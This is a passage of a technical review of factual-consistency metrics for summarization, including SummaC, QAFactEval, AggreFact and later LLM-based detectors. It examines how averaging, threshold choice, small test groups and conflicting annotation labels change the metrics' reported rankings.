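| All six, by number of test items | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
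| All six, by precision | 77.2 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| Without CoGenSumm | 76.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.7 |
| Without XSumFaith | 76.0 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 |
| Without Polytope | 76.8 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 69.2 |
| Without FactCC | 71.4 | 72.1 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Without SummEval | 73.0 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.7 |
| Without FRANK | 73.0 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 66.8 |

SummaC-Conv scores higher than QuestEval in every row, so the claim that it is the better metric on this benchmark holds up, but its lead varies from 1.5 to 7.6 points depending on the row. Only removing FactCC changes the order, putting FFLM first and QuestEval ahead of SummaC-ZS.

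Neither alternative weighting is clearly better than equal weights. Weighting by dataset size gives Polytope more influence than FactCC, although Polytope's balanced accuracy is estimated less precisely. Weighting by the precision of each estimate corrects this, but then FRANK gets about half of the total weight. Equal weights are at least simple and anyone can reproduce them.

Another approach is to rank the metrics on each dataset and combine the ranks. On other language benchmarks, the method of combining scores can change which system comes first. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) reports that the 16th entry on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, moves to first place if a geometric or harmonic mean replaces the ordinary one. In *What are the best systems?* (2022), the ordinary mean and two rank-based methods produced three different winners on eight of nine datasets.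 The rank-based orders changed less than the mean-based order when tasks were added or removed. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) reports that multiplying one task's scores by a constant changes the mean but not the ranks.

That last problem is milder in SummaC, where every score is a balanced accuracy. Averaging ranks instead of scores would still limit the influence of the wide spread of scores on FactCC. Among the eight metrics that Laban and colleagues tested, SummaC-Conv has an average rank of 1.7, SummaC-ZS 2.7 and QuestEval 3.0, which is the same order as before. But ranks discard the size of each difference, so QuestEval's half-point win on FRANK counts as much as a 20-point win would, as long as no other metric scored in between.

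### QAFactEval and its 14 percent

Fabbri and colleagues wanted to know whether question-based metrics did badly because of the approach or because of poorly chosen components. They tried different ways of choosing phrases to ask about, writing questions, answering them and comparing the answers. These choices mattered a lot; for example, asking only about names instead of all noun phrases lowered the average on the validation data from 77.5 to 66.4.

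Their test results use the corrected Polytope labels and a smaller version of XSumFaith, with 996 test summaries instead of 1,250:

| Dataset | QuestEval | SummaC-Conv | Entailment, sentence by sentence | QAFactEval | QAFactEval combined with SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 59.4 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| XSumFaith | 61.9 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Polytope, corrected | 73.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
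| FactCC | 66.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| SummEval | 68.4 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| FRANK | 79.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Average | 68.2 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 |

The QAFactEval abstract reports a "14% average improvement over previous QA-based metrics". This is the relative increase from QuestEval's score of 68.2 to QAFactEval's 77.8, a difference of 9.6 points. Laban and colleagues reported their five-point lead in percentage points, so it is not comparable with the 14 percent. A relative figure is also hard to interpret here because guessing scores 50. Measured from 50, QAFactEval's improvement over QuestEval would be 53 percent.

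QAFactEval has a much smaller lead, 2.1 points, over the strongest competitor that Fabbri and colleagues tested, the plain entailment model applied sentence by sentence. Its lead over SummaC-Conv is 3.6 points before rounding, but two-thirds of that comes from CoGenSumm, the smallest test set. Without CoGenSumm, the lead over SummaC-Conv is 1.4 points.

The last column is for a version that Fabbri and colleagues trained separately on each dataset's validation labels, an advantage the other metrics didn't have. Its lead over the best earlier metric for each dataset was statistically significant on FRANK and for the overall average, but not on the other five datasets.

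SummaC-Conv's average is almost the same in the two papers, at 74.4 and 74.3, because large changes on individual datasets happened to nearly cancel out. Its Polytope score rose by 13.3 points with the corrected labels, while its scores on CoGenSumm, XSumFaith, FactCC and SummEval fell by a total of 14.4. SummaC-ZS fell by 10.8 points on CoGenSumm, although both papers list the same number of test items. The threshold may be the reason, since CoGenSumm's validation set seems to have a very different class balance from its test set. Running a published metric again can change its score on one dataset by more than the gap between most of the leading metrics.

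### The case for an average

Relying on a single dataset would be worse than averaging over several, because it could hide a model's poor results on the others. The entailment model DocNLI has the highest Polytope score in the QAFactEval paper, 84.7, but scores 49.6 on CoGenSumm, no better than guessing. The FactCC classifier also does respectably on its own dataset but poorly on most others.

Averaging also reduces sampling error. With 70 percent recall on both classes, the 95 percent margin of error for the six-dataset average is about 2.1 points, smaller than for any single dataset. A metric that is slightly better on every dataset can therefore have a statistically significant lead overall without having one on most of the datasets. And someone who needs one metric for many kinds of summaries has to combine the scores in some way.

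That margin covers only the choice of test items from the same six datasets. It doesn't show whether a metric would also win on a seventh. A rough way to estimate this is to treat the six differences between two metrics as a sample:

interval = mean difference ± 2.57 · s / √6

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and 2.57 is the usual multiplier for a 95 percent interval with six values. For SummaC-Conv minus QuestEval, the interval runs from about −6 to +16 points, so the lead might not carry over to other datasets. For QAFactEval minus QuestEval, it runs from about +3 to +17, because QAFactEval scores higher on all six datasets. The six datasets are not a random sample, so these intervals are only a guide. But unlike the two averages alone, they distinguish a broad lead from one that depends on a single dataset.

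A results table should include the score on each dataset, a confidence interval for each score and for the average, and the number of datasets on which each metric wins or loses. It also helps to give the average without the dataset that contributes most to the top metric's lead.

### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

Papers now commonly report scores by dataset. Many recent ones use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets that pair claims with source documents. *HalluGuard* (2025), for example, lists each model's score on all eleven and ranks the models by average balanced accuracy.

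Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, scored detectors by macro-F1 on those eleven datasets and one more. Their detector averaged 86.4 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, and they conclude that theirs "outperforms" GPT-5.2. Their detector won on four datasets, lost on seven and tied on one. It led by 7.4 points on a set of meeting summaries, and without that set GPT-5.2 would be ahead on average by about 0.3. Their table gives the standard deviation across datasets, which measures how much a detector's score varies from one dataset to another but doesn't measure the uncertainty in its average.

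Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three language models as judges on the original six datasets and plotted the results for each dataset. Qwen 3, the best judge overall, scored 79.4 ± 0.32 in a single run, but another model beat it on XSumFaith, and SummaC-Conv still led on FactCC. The ± 0.32 covers only the variation between three runs on the same summaries, not the additional uncertainty from having a limited number of summaries.

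Godbole and Jia (2025) show in *Verify with Caution* that even a full table of balanced accuracies can hide disagreements between detectors. They compared two detectors with similar averages, 77.4 and 76.2, on the LLM-AggreFact data, which they split into 14 datasets. On five of these, the detectors agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Godbole and Jia recommend reporting error rates for each class separately.

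Some papers do give intervals. Bai and colleagues report them for accuracy on each type of error. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which measures the factuality of language models' own answers, gives a single average to make comparison easier, along with each part's score and its 95 percent interval. *Thomson* uses plain accuracy for both CoGenSumm and XSumFaith, so neither score is comparable with the SummaC results.

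The most complete report is *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), in which a company tests its own commercial checker on all of LLM-AggreFact's test data. The checker, which combines answers from three models, averaged 79.51, with a 95 percent interval from 78.47 to 80.53. Hobbs and Hinson note that the benchmark's public leaderboard gives no intervals, although its top five systems are within about one point of each other.

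Hobbs and Hinson also compared the checker with one of its component models. The checker scored higher on six datasets and lower on five, with an average lead of 1.66 points. About half of that lead came from one set of news summaries, which has only 57 unsupported claims. Without this set, the average lead was 0.90 points, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.66. They published the checker's answer for every claim, so other researchers can recalculate its average with different weights.

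## AggreFact: the same data regrouped by the age of the summarizer

A metric's score on one dataset also averages over summarizers of very different quality. Tang and colleagues suspected that newer metrics had mostly become better at finding mistakes that newer summarizers no longer made. To test this, they built AggreFact, which sorts labelled summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. They released it in 2022 and added tests of ChatGPT in 2023.

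### Nine datasets and three generations

AggreFact includes five of the six SummaC datasets. It leaves out CoGenSumm, which Falke and colleagues had designed for ranking. The four additions are CLIFF and three sets named after their first authors: Wang'20 (the QAGS summaries), Cao'22 and Goyal'21. Tang and colleagues used the corrected Polytope labels, removed duplicates, and relabelled by hand 100 summaries on which two datasets disagreed. They then divided the summarizers into three generations:

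- OLD: systems from before the Transformer, such as the pointer-generator, Bottom-Up and TConvS2S
- EXFORMER: early Transformers, such as BertSum, BertS2S and GPT-2
- FTSOTA, for "fine-tuned state of the art": BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which learned from huge amounts of general text before training on summaries

The newest of these systems date from about 2020, so "state of the art" describes the field before people began using large language models to summarize. These are the numbers of test summaries:

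| Dataset | Collection | OLD | EXFORMER | FTSOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | CNN/DM | 503 | – | – |
| SummEval | CNN/DM | 548 | 50 | 200 |
| FRANK | CNN/DM | 523 | 175 | 175 |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | 450 | 150 | 34 |
| Wang'20 | CNN/DM | 117 | – | – |
| Goyal'21 | CNN/DM | 25 | – | – |
| CLIFF | CNN/DM | – | – | 150 |
| **All CNN/DM** | | **2,166** | **375** | **559** |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 430 | 423 | – |
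| Cao'22 | XSum | – | – | 239 |
| CLIFF | XSum | – | – | 150 |
| Wang'20 | XSum | – | – | 119 |
| Goyal'21 | XSum | – | – | 50 |
| **All XSum** | | **430** | **423** | **558** |

The validation sets add 4,808 summaries to these 4,511. FRANK's XSum summaries are missing, presumably because they duplicate those in XSumFaith.

OLD systems produced 70 percent of the CNN/DM test summaries, and FTSOTA systems produced 18 percent. If every summary counts equally, a metric that gains three points on OLD and loses ten on FTSOTA still improves its overall CNN/DM score, even though it has become worse at checking summaries from FTSOTA systems such as BART.

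### Results by generation

Tang and colleagues tested five trained metrics and four ways of prompting ChatGPT. They set a separate threshold for each metric on every dataset and generation of summarizers. The scores below are average balanced accuracy, weighted by the number of summaries. The parse-based metric has no score for older XSum systems because it was trained on XSumFaith.

| Metric | CNN/DM: OLD | CNN/DM: EXFORMER | CNN/DM: FTSOTA | XSum: OLD | XSum: EXFORMER | XSum: FTSOTA |
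|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-based metric | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
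| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT, 1 to 5 | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On CNN/DM, every metric scores lower on FTSOTA than on OLD. QAFactEval falls from 80.3 to 61.6, while QuestEval, the weakest metric on OLD, loses only 1.5 points. QAFactEval leads QuestEval by 75.6 to 64.8 over all three CNN/DM generations, weighted by size, but trails it by 2.1 points on FTSOTA alone.

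Tang and colleagues attribute the fall to newer systems making subtler errors, which are harder to detect than the obvious errors of old systems, such as repetition. Repetition is an odd example, because they count repetitive Polytope summaries as consistent. The three groups also contain different mixes of datasets. FactCC makes up almost a quarter of the OLD group and none of the other two, and its isolated sentences suit several metrics unusually well.

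Comparing generations within a single dataset avoids that problem, since the same annotators followed the same rules:

| Metric | SummEval: OLD | SummEval: FTSOTA | FRANK: OLD | FRANK: FTSOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-based metric | 66.1 | 45.2 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| QuestEval | 64.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 62.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 77.3 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 57.0 |
| SummaC-Conv | 80.1 | 82.7 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | 81.4 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 54.7 |
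| ChatGPT, yes or no | 73.5 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 51.9 |

QAFactEval loses 16 points on SummEval and 23 on FRANK, so mixing datasets does not fully explain its drop. Results for the other metrics are more mixed. On SummEval, SummaC-Conv and the yes-or-no ChatGPT prompt score slightly higher on the newer systems, but these systems made so few errors that the scores are very uncertain.

Subtler errors may not fully explain the fall on FRANK either. Its OLD group mixes three systems with very different error rates, so a metric can score higher there just by separating the systems. That isn't possible in the FTSOTA group, which contains only BART.

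On XSum, metric scores do not fall steadily as the summarizers get newer. Six of the eight metrics with complete results score higher on FTSOTA than on OLD. But all the older XSum summaries come from XSumFaith and all the newer ones from four other datasets with different annotators and rules, so the comparison can't show whether errors on XSum became harder to detect.

### Groups too small for balanced accuracy

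Some combinations of dataset and summarizer generation contain very few summaries. Polytope has only 34 in the FTSOTA group, where scores range from 0.176 for QuestEval to 0.971 for SummaC-ZS. All the scores are multiples of 1/34, as plain accuracy on 34 items always is. Balanced accuracy normally gives such multiples only if all the summaries belong to one class or if they split evenly, 17 to 17. These summaries can't split evenly, because BART wrote them and Polytope's annotators marked only two inaccuracies in BART's entire output. The scores are therefore probably either plain accuracy or balanced accuracy on a single class.

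All 34 summaries are therefore probably consistent, so "balanced accuracy" here is the share of them that a metric labels consistent. QuestEval labeled 6 consistent, and SummaC-ZS labeled 33. A program that labeled everything consistent would score 100 percent instead of the usual 50.

QuestEval rejected 28 good summaries, possibly because its threshold for this group was chosen using only 34 validation summaries. If only one of those was inconsistent and it got a fairly high score, the best threshold would have been just above that score. Catching that summary would add 50 points to balanced accuracy on the validation set, and rejecting most of the good ones would subtract less than that. This is a guess, but it would explain the low scores.

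These 34 summaries make up only 6 percent of the CNN/DM FTSOTA group, but leaving them out changes the order of the metrics:

| Metric | All 559 summaries | Without Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 66.2 | 64.4 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 61.2 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 63.5 |
| Parse-based metric | 59.4 | 61.4 |

QuestEval and SummaC-ZS are nearly tied on the full group but 5.5 points apart without Polytope.

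Goyal'21 has a similar problem. On its 25 CNN/DM test summaries, all the scores are multiples of 1/48, and none is above 0.5. This suggests that 24 summaries belong to one class and only one to the other, since balanced accuracy would then be

score = a/48 + b/2

where a is the number of correct answers among the 24, and b is 1 if the metric gets the remaining summary right and 0 if it doesn't. Every score below 0.5 means that the metric got that summary wrong. QuestEval's 0.146, for example, corresponds to 7 right answers out of 24. A correct answer on the lone summary would have raised its score to 0.646. The effect on the whole OLD group is small, about 0.6 points, but the 25 summaries are useless as a separate test.

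The results for two XSum datasets have a different fault, probably a copying error. Cao'22 has 239 FTSOTA summaries and CLIFF has 150, but the preprint lists identical scores for both, to three decimal places, on six of the nine metrics. Weighted averages of the scores by dataset match the main results for the other three metrics but differ by 0.1 to 1.9 points for these six, so the main results probably come from the correct figures. An earlier version of the table repeated FRANK's EXFORMER scores in its FTSOTA row, and the later version has different numbers there. Readers who need the Cao'22 or CLIFF scores should first check the version that Tang and colleagues published at ACL in July 2023.

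### Separate and single thresholds

Tang and colleagues ran a second test, on FTSOTA summaries only, with one threshold per metric. The ± figures are 95 percent intervals.

| Metric | CNN/DM: separate | CNN/DM: single | XSum: separate | XSum: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-based metric | 59.4 | 65.4 ± 4.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 ± 2.3 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 ± 3.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 ± 2.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 ± 3.8 | 56.1 | 56.4 ± 1.2 |
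| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 ± 3.9 | 67.0 | 65.0 ± 2.2 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 ± 4.1 | 65.9 | 63.9 ± 2.4 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 66.2 | 56.3 ± 2.9 | 62.6 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 49.7 | 52.5 ± 3.3 | 56.0 | 55.9 ± 2.1 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 48.0 | 53.7 ± 3.5 | 53.6 | 54.9 ± 1.9 |
| ChatGPT, 1 to 5 | 55.8 | 56.3 ± 3.1 | 57.7 | 57.8 ± 0.2 |

On CNN/DM, SummaC-Conv drops from 70.3 to 61.0 and QuestEval rises from 63.7 to 70.2, which reverses their order. QuestEval's lead is statistically significant over the ChatGPT prompts but not over the other trained metrics. On XSum, the parse-based metric is significantly better than all the others.

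The yes-or-no ChatGPT prompt also falls by almost ten points on CNN/DM, even though it has no threshold, so something besides the threshold must have changed between the two tests. SummaC-Conv's drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it depends heavily on a well-chosen threshold. The most likely explanation is that the first test averages four balanced accuracies, one for each dataset, while the second calculates a single balanced accuracy over all 559 summaries.

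That matters because SummEval and Polytope have very few inconsistent FTSOTA summaries. In the first test, those few determine half of a metric's score on SummEval. In the second, they are a small part of a pool in which most of the inconsistent summaries probably come from FRANK and CLIFF. The scores by dataset, all with separate thresholds, fit this explanation:

| Dataset | SummaC-Conv | QuestEval |
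|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| Polytope | 73.5 | 17.6 |
| FRANK | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| CLIFF | 64.9 | 74.0 |

QuestEval was already ahead on FRANK and CLIFF before anyone changed the thresholds, so the reversal seems to depend at least as much on how the summaries were averaged as on the thresholds. Pooling makes the score less dependent on a few summaries, but it again lets a metric gain points by distinguishing one dataset from another.

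### Later metrics on the same summaries

Several later teams adopted the single-threshold test. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) and *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) present similar metrics. Each uses a language model to split a summary into short factual claims, then checks every claim with an entailment model, first against single sentences of the article and then, if necessary, against longer passages.

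FENICE averages the claims' scores, while FIZZ takes the lowest. Taking the lowest score makes FIZZ much less likely to miss a single false statement, but one mistake by the entailment model can give a good summary a low score.

| Metric | CNN/DM: FTSOTA | XSum: FTSOTA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZZ | 72.6 ± 3.0 | 69.3 ± 1.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| FENICE, claims from GPT-3.5 | 70.5 ± 1.8 | 72.8 ± 0.3 | Scirè and colleagues |
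| FENICE, claims from a small model | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 70.1 ± 1.8 | Scirè and colleagues |
| MENLI | 63.4 ± 2.8 | 59.0 ± 1.8 | Scirè and colleagues |
| AlignScore | 62.7 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 1.9 | Scirè and colleagues |
| TrueTeacher | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 74.9 ± 1.2 | Scirè and colleagues |
| FActScore | 60.8 ± 3.2 | 68.0 ± 2.0 | Yang and colleagues |

MENLI and AlignScore are entailment-style metrics, TrueTeacher is a classifier trained on labels from a language model, and FActScore also checks individual facts. FIZZ and FENICE do well on both collections, while QuestEval does well only on CNN/DM. FIZZ averages 71.0 and FENICE 71.6, which is too close to rank them.

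Both teams removed parts of their metrics to see which ones helped. When Yang and colleagues checked whole sentences instead of separate facts, the average fell from 71.0 to 64.7. Scirè and colleagues gained 2.9 points from splitting summaries into claims, and 10.1 from giving the entailment model longer passages.

AlignScore shows how much the choice of test can matter. With separate thresholds, Scirè and colleagues measured its score as 80.2 on XSum, the highest of any metric, and 53.5 on CNN/DM, hardly better than guessing. In the single-threshold test, its scores on the two datasets are less than seven points apart.

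A third option is to tune nothing. *MiniCheck* (2024) reuses AggreFact's FTSOTA summaries in a larger benchmark and places every metric's threshold at the midpoint of its range, usually 0.5. For the CNN/DM summaries, the three methods give these scores:

| Metric | Separate thresholds | Single threshold | Fixed midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 65.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
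| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| Parse-based metric | 59.4 | 65.4 | 50.8 |
| AlignScore | 53.5 | 62.7 | 52.4 |

QAFactEval's scores range from 54.3 to 67.8 on the same summaries and labels. Using the midpoint as the threshold is a fair test for someone who wants to use a metric without labelling any data, but it penalizes metrics whose scores lie mostly on one side of it. With no tuning, the best model in *MiniCheck* scored 69.9 on CNN/DM and 74.3 on XSum, and GPT-4 scored 66.7 and 76.5.

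ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) used it on AggreFact in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*. SummaC-ZS scored higher than SummaC-Conv on both CNN/DM (74.5 to 72.1) and XSum (70.3 to 67.8). However, the paper averaged over datasets without separating older and newer summarizers, so its results don't show how well either metric handles the newer ones. ROC-AUC also can't be calculated for a group with only one class, such as Polytope's 34 summaries.

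Errors in the labels have also limited scores on this part of AggreFact. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), no metric or language model reached a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on the summaries by Transformer models. An annotator then checked 101 of the explanations that language models had given for supposed errors. Eighty of them correctly or partly correctly identified an inconsistency that the original label had missed, so at least 6 percent of the labels are wrong.

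## Do the datasets agree on what counts as an error?

Comparing FRANK with XSumFaith shows directly whether two teams agree, because Pagnoni and colleagues took FRANK's XSum summaries from the same four systems that Maynez and colleagues had studied for XSumFaith. FRANK's annotators found errors in more of each system's summaries than XSumFaith's annotators did.

| System | Summaries with an error, XSumFaith (%) | Summaries with an error, FRANK (%) | Difference |
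|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 75.3 | 96.9 | 21.6 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 89.8 | 11.3 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 96.9 | 17.6 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 83.7 | 10.6 |
| Average | 76.6 | 91.8 | 15.3 |

BertS2S comes first in both datasets, but the pointer-generator is second in XSumFaith and ties for last in FRANK.

XSum summaries have only one sentence, so judging each sentence is the same as judging the whole summary. The rule for combining annotators' judgements matters much more. XSumFaith counts an error only if there are three matching marks, while FRANK counts one if at least two of three workers reject the sentence.

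*TRUE* recounted XSumFaith with a looser two-out-of-three rule and found 89.8 percent of summaries inconsistent, but that figure includes the journalists' summaries. Under the stricter rule, 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries were inconsistent, so at least that many must be inconsistent under the looser one. The rate for the four programs is therefore between 87 and 93 percent, which includes FRANK's average of 91.8. The counting rule alone could explain the whole gap between the two datasets' averages.

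It doesn't explain why the gap is twice as large for some systems as for others. One possible reason is that FRANK counts garbled text as an error. Maynez and colleagues recorded incoherence separately and found it in 20.3 percent of summaries from the pointer-generator, which has the largest gap, and 9.5 percent of those from BertS2S, which has the smallest. But TConvS2S was incoherent almost as often as the pointer-generator (17.7 percent), and its gap is only 11 points. Chance may also contribute, since FRANK's published rates seem to cover only 98 summaries per system, which gives a margin of error of 3 to 7 points.

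The annotators differed too, since only FRANK used crowd workers, and the published rates can't separate this effect from that of the rules.

### One hundred conflicting labels

When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates from AggreFact, they found 100 summaries that had different labels in two datasets. Ninety-eight of the conflicts were between FRANK and XSumFaith, and two were between FRANK and SummEval.

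If all 1,000 of FRANK's XSum summaries also appear in XSumFaith, the two datasets agree on about 90 percent of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because both label nearly everything inconsistent. Suppose FRANK labels 8 percent of these summaries consistent and XSumFaith labels 10 percent. With 98 conflicts, the labels must then divide like this:

| | Consistent in XSumFaith | Inconsistent in XSumFaith |
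|---|---|---|
| Consistent in FRANK | 41 | 39 |
| Inconsistent in FRANK | 59 | 861 |

The kappa is only 0.40, and fewer than half of the summaries labeled consistent in either dataset are labeled consistent in both. A detector that reproduced FRANK's labels perfectly would have a balanced accuracy of about 68 percent on XSumFaith. These are rough estimates, but the detector's score stays between 66 and 70 percent when XSumFaith's share of consistent summaries is varied from 7 to 13 percent. The best XSumFaith score in the SummaC paper was 66.4 percent, from SummaC-Conv. Uncertain labels may therefore explain much of why scores on XSumFaith are low.

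Tang and colleagues settled the 100 conflicts by relabelling those summaries themselves. They relabelled no others, because having several versions of the same dataset could cause confusion. Their corrections therefore miss any mistakes that both teams made and any in summaries that only one team labelled.

### Nine ways to label a summary

The nine AggreFact datasets differ in what annotators marked and in the labels they could choose.

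| Dataset | Unit | Labels | Separate label for true additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Isolated sentence | Consistent, inconsistent | No |
| Wang'20 | Sentence | Consistent, inconsistent | No |
| SummEval | Whole summary | 1 to 5 | No |
| Polytope | Words | Five accuracy and three fluency errors | No |
| XSumFaith | Words | Intrinsic, extrinsic | No |
| FRANK | Sentence | Seven error types, other | No |
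| Goyal'21 | Words | Intrinsic or extrinsic, each divided into entity, event, noun phrase and other | No |
| CLIFF | Words | Intrinsic, extrinsic, world knowledge, correct | Yes |
| Cao'22 | Names, dates and similar items | Not hallucinated, intrinsic, true addition, false addition | Yes |

They also treat garbled sentences differently. FRANK and Wang'20 count them as inconsistent, for example, while FactCC leaves them out.

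### Combining the error types

To compare errors across datasets, Tang and colleagues surveyed the types that earlier papers had used and reduced them to two distinctions. An error is either intrinsic or extrinsic, and it affects either a noun phrase or a predicate, meaning the main verb and words closely tied to it. Here are examples based on the article about the Oslo museum:

| | Noun phrase | Predicate |
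|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The museum will reopen on Tuesday | The water damaged 40 paintings |
| Extrinsic | Staff carried the paintings to a nearby school | The director apologized for the flood |

Tuesday appears in the article, but as the day the pipe burst. The school and the apology do not appear in it. Tang and colleagues added two categories for whole-sentence errors, intrinsic and extrinsic.

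Only XSumFaith, CLIFF, Goyal'21 and FRANK had labels detailed enough to convert. For XSumFaith and CLIFF, a program checked whether the marked words included a predicate. If they did, the error became a predicate error, and otherwise a noun phrase error. Goyal'21 already used similar categories, and Tang and colleagues corrected the conversion of its 150 examples by hand. FRANK's labels apply to whole sentences, so they had to convert each type by a fixed rule:

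| FRANK type | Converted type |
|---|---|
| Entity, out of article | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| Predicate, grammatical | Extrinsic predicate |
| Circumstance, coreference | Intrinsic noun phrase |
| All others | Intrinsic predicate |

### Where the conversion breaks down

FRANK's own example of an entity error is "The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019". Its source text mentions the FDA, the vaccine and 2019, so the error is intrinsic, but the rule classifies it as extrinsic. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that entity errors can be intrinsic or extrinsic. They also found that out-of-article errors can affect a predicate instead of a noun phrase.

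They checked 30 inconsistent summaries each from XSumFaith, FRANK and CLIFF and judged the conversion more than 90 percent accurate, with the lowest accuracy on FRANK. The check was small, and they had designed the conversion themselves. Some of the problems they noticed came from the original labels, which called errors intrinsic that they considered extrinsic, or the reverse.

After conversion, FRANK and XSumFaith still show very different error distributions for the same four systems. They differ most in their shares of extrinsic noun phrase and intrinsic predicate errors.

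BART's errors also look different across datasets. In Goyal'21, its errors on XSum are mostly intrinsic, while CLIFF has more extrinsic noun phrase errors. On CNN/DM, CLIFF has more intrinsic noun phrase errors and FRANK has more extrinsic predicate errors. The summaries may cover different articles, so some of this variation could be real. But FRANK's extrinsic predicate errors come largely from the conversion, which puts garbled sentences in that group. In FRANK's original results for BART, grammatical errors are about four times as common as predicate errors.

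Tang and colleagues estimate that extrinsic errors make up about half of all errors on CNN/DM, slightly less for newer systems, and about 70 percent on XSum. For XSum, they used XSumFaith's labels and left out FRANK's, whose conversion they trusted less. The CNN/DM figure is less reliable because it depends partly on FRANK.

### Which errors metrics catch

Tang and colleagues then took the inconsistent summaries with each type of error and measured the share that a metric flags, which is its recall for that type. The table leaves out errors that affect whole sentences. "Noun" stands for noun phrase.

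| Metric | Intrinsic noun: CNN/DM | Intrinsic noun: XSum | Intrinsic predicate: CNN/DM | Intrinsic predicate: XSum | Extrinsic noun: CNN/DM | Extrinsic noun: XSum | Extrinsic predicate: CNN/DM | Extrinsic predicate: XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-based metric | 59.6 | – | 53.3 | – | 67.7 | – | 62.8 | – |
| QuestEval | 62.8 | 33.2 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 72.3 | 40.6 | 68.2 | 50.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1 | 50.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 81.8 | 48.6 | 72.1 | 47.5 |
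| SummaC-Conv | 62.8 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 76.4 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| QAFactEval | 56.3 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 56.3 | 83.2 | 45.0 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 52.7 | 83.4 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 54.1 | 83.2 | 60.0 | 91.2 | 61.8 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 89.5 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 53.7 | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| ChatGPT, 1 to 5 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 64.7 | 56.6 | 74.6 |

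The AggreFact paper says the ChatGPT metrics have 20 to 30 percent higher recall on CNN/DM than on XSum, but its table doesn't support this. The two yes-or-no prompts have higher recall on XSum for every error type, by 11 to 41 points. The 0-to-100 prompt does better on CNN/DM, but by at most 18 points, and the results for the 1-to-5 prompt are mixed.

A metric can also get high recall by rejecting almost every summary. The reasoning prompt caught about 84 percent of the errors on XSum, but its balanced accuracy on the older XSum systems was 50.1, about the same as guessing. If its recall there was also about 84 percent, it passed only about 16 percent of the consistent summaries. Comparing error types within one metric and collection is safer, because the same threshold applies to all of them.

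Extrinsic noun phrase errors were the easiest type for all five trained metrics to detect on CNN/DM, but the hardest for QAFactEval and all four ChatGPT prompts on XSum. Tang and colleagues conclude that summarizers make fundamentally different errors in the two collections, even within the same error type.

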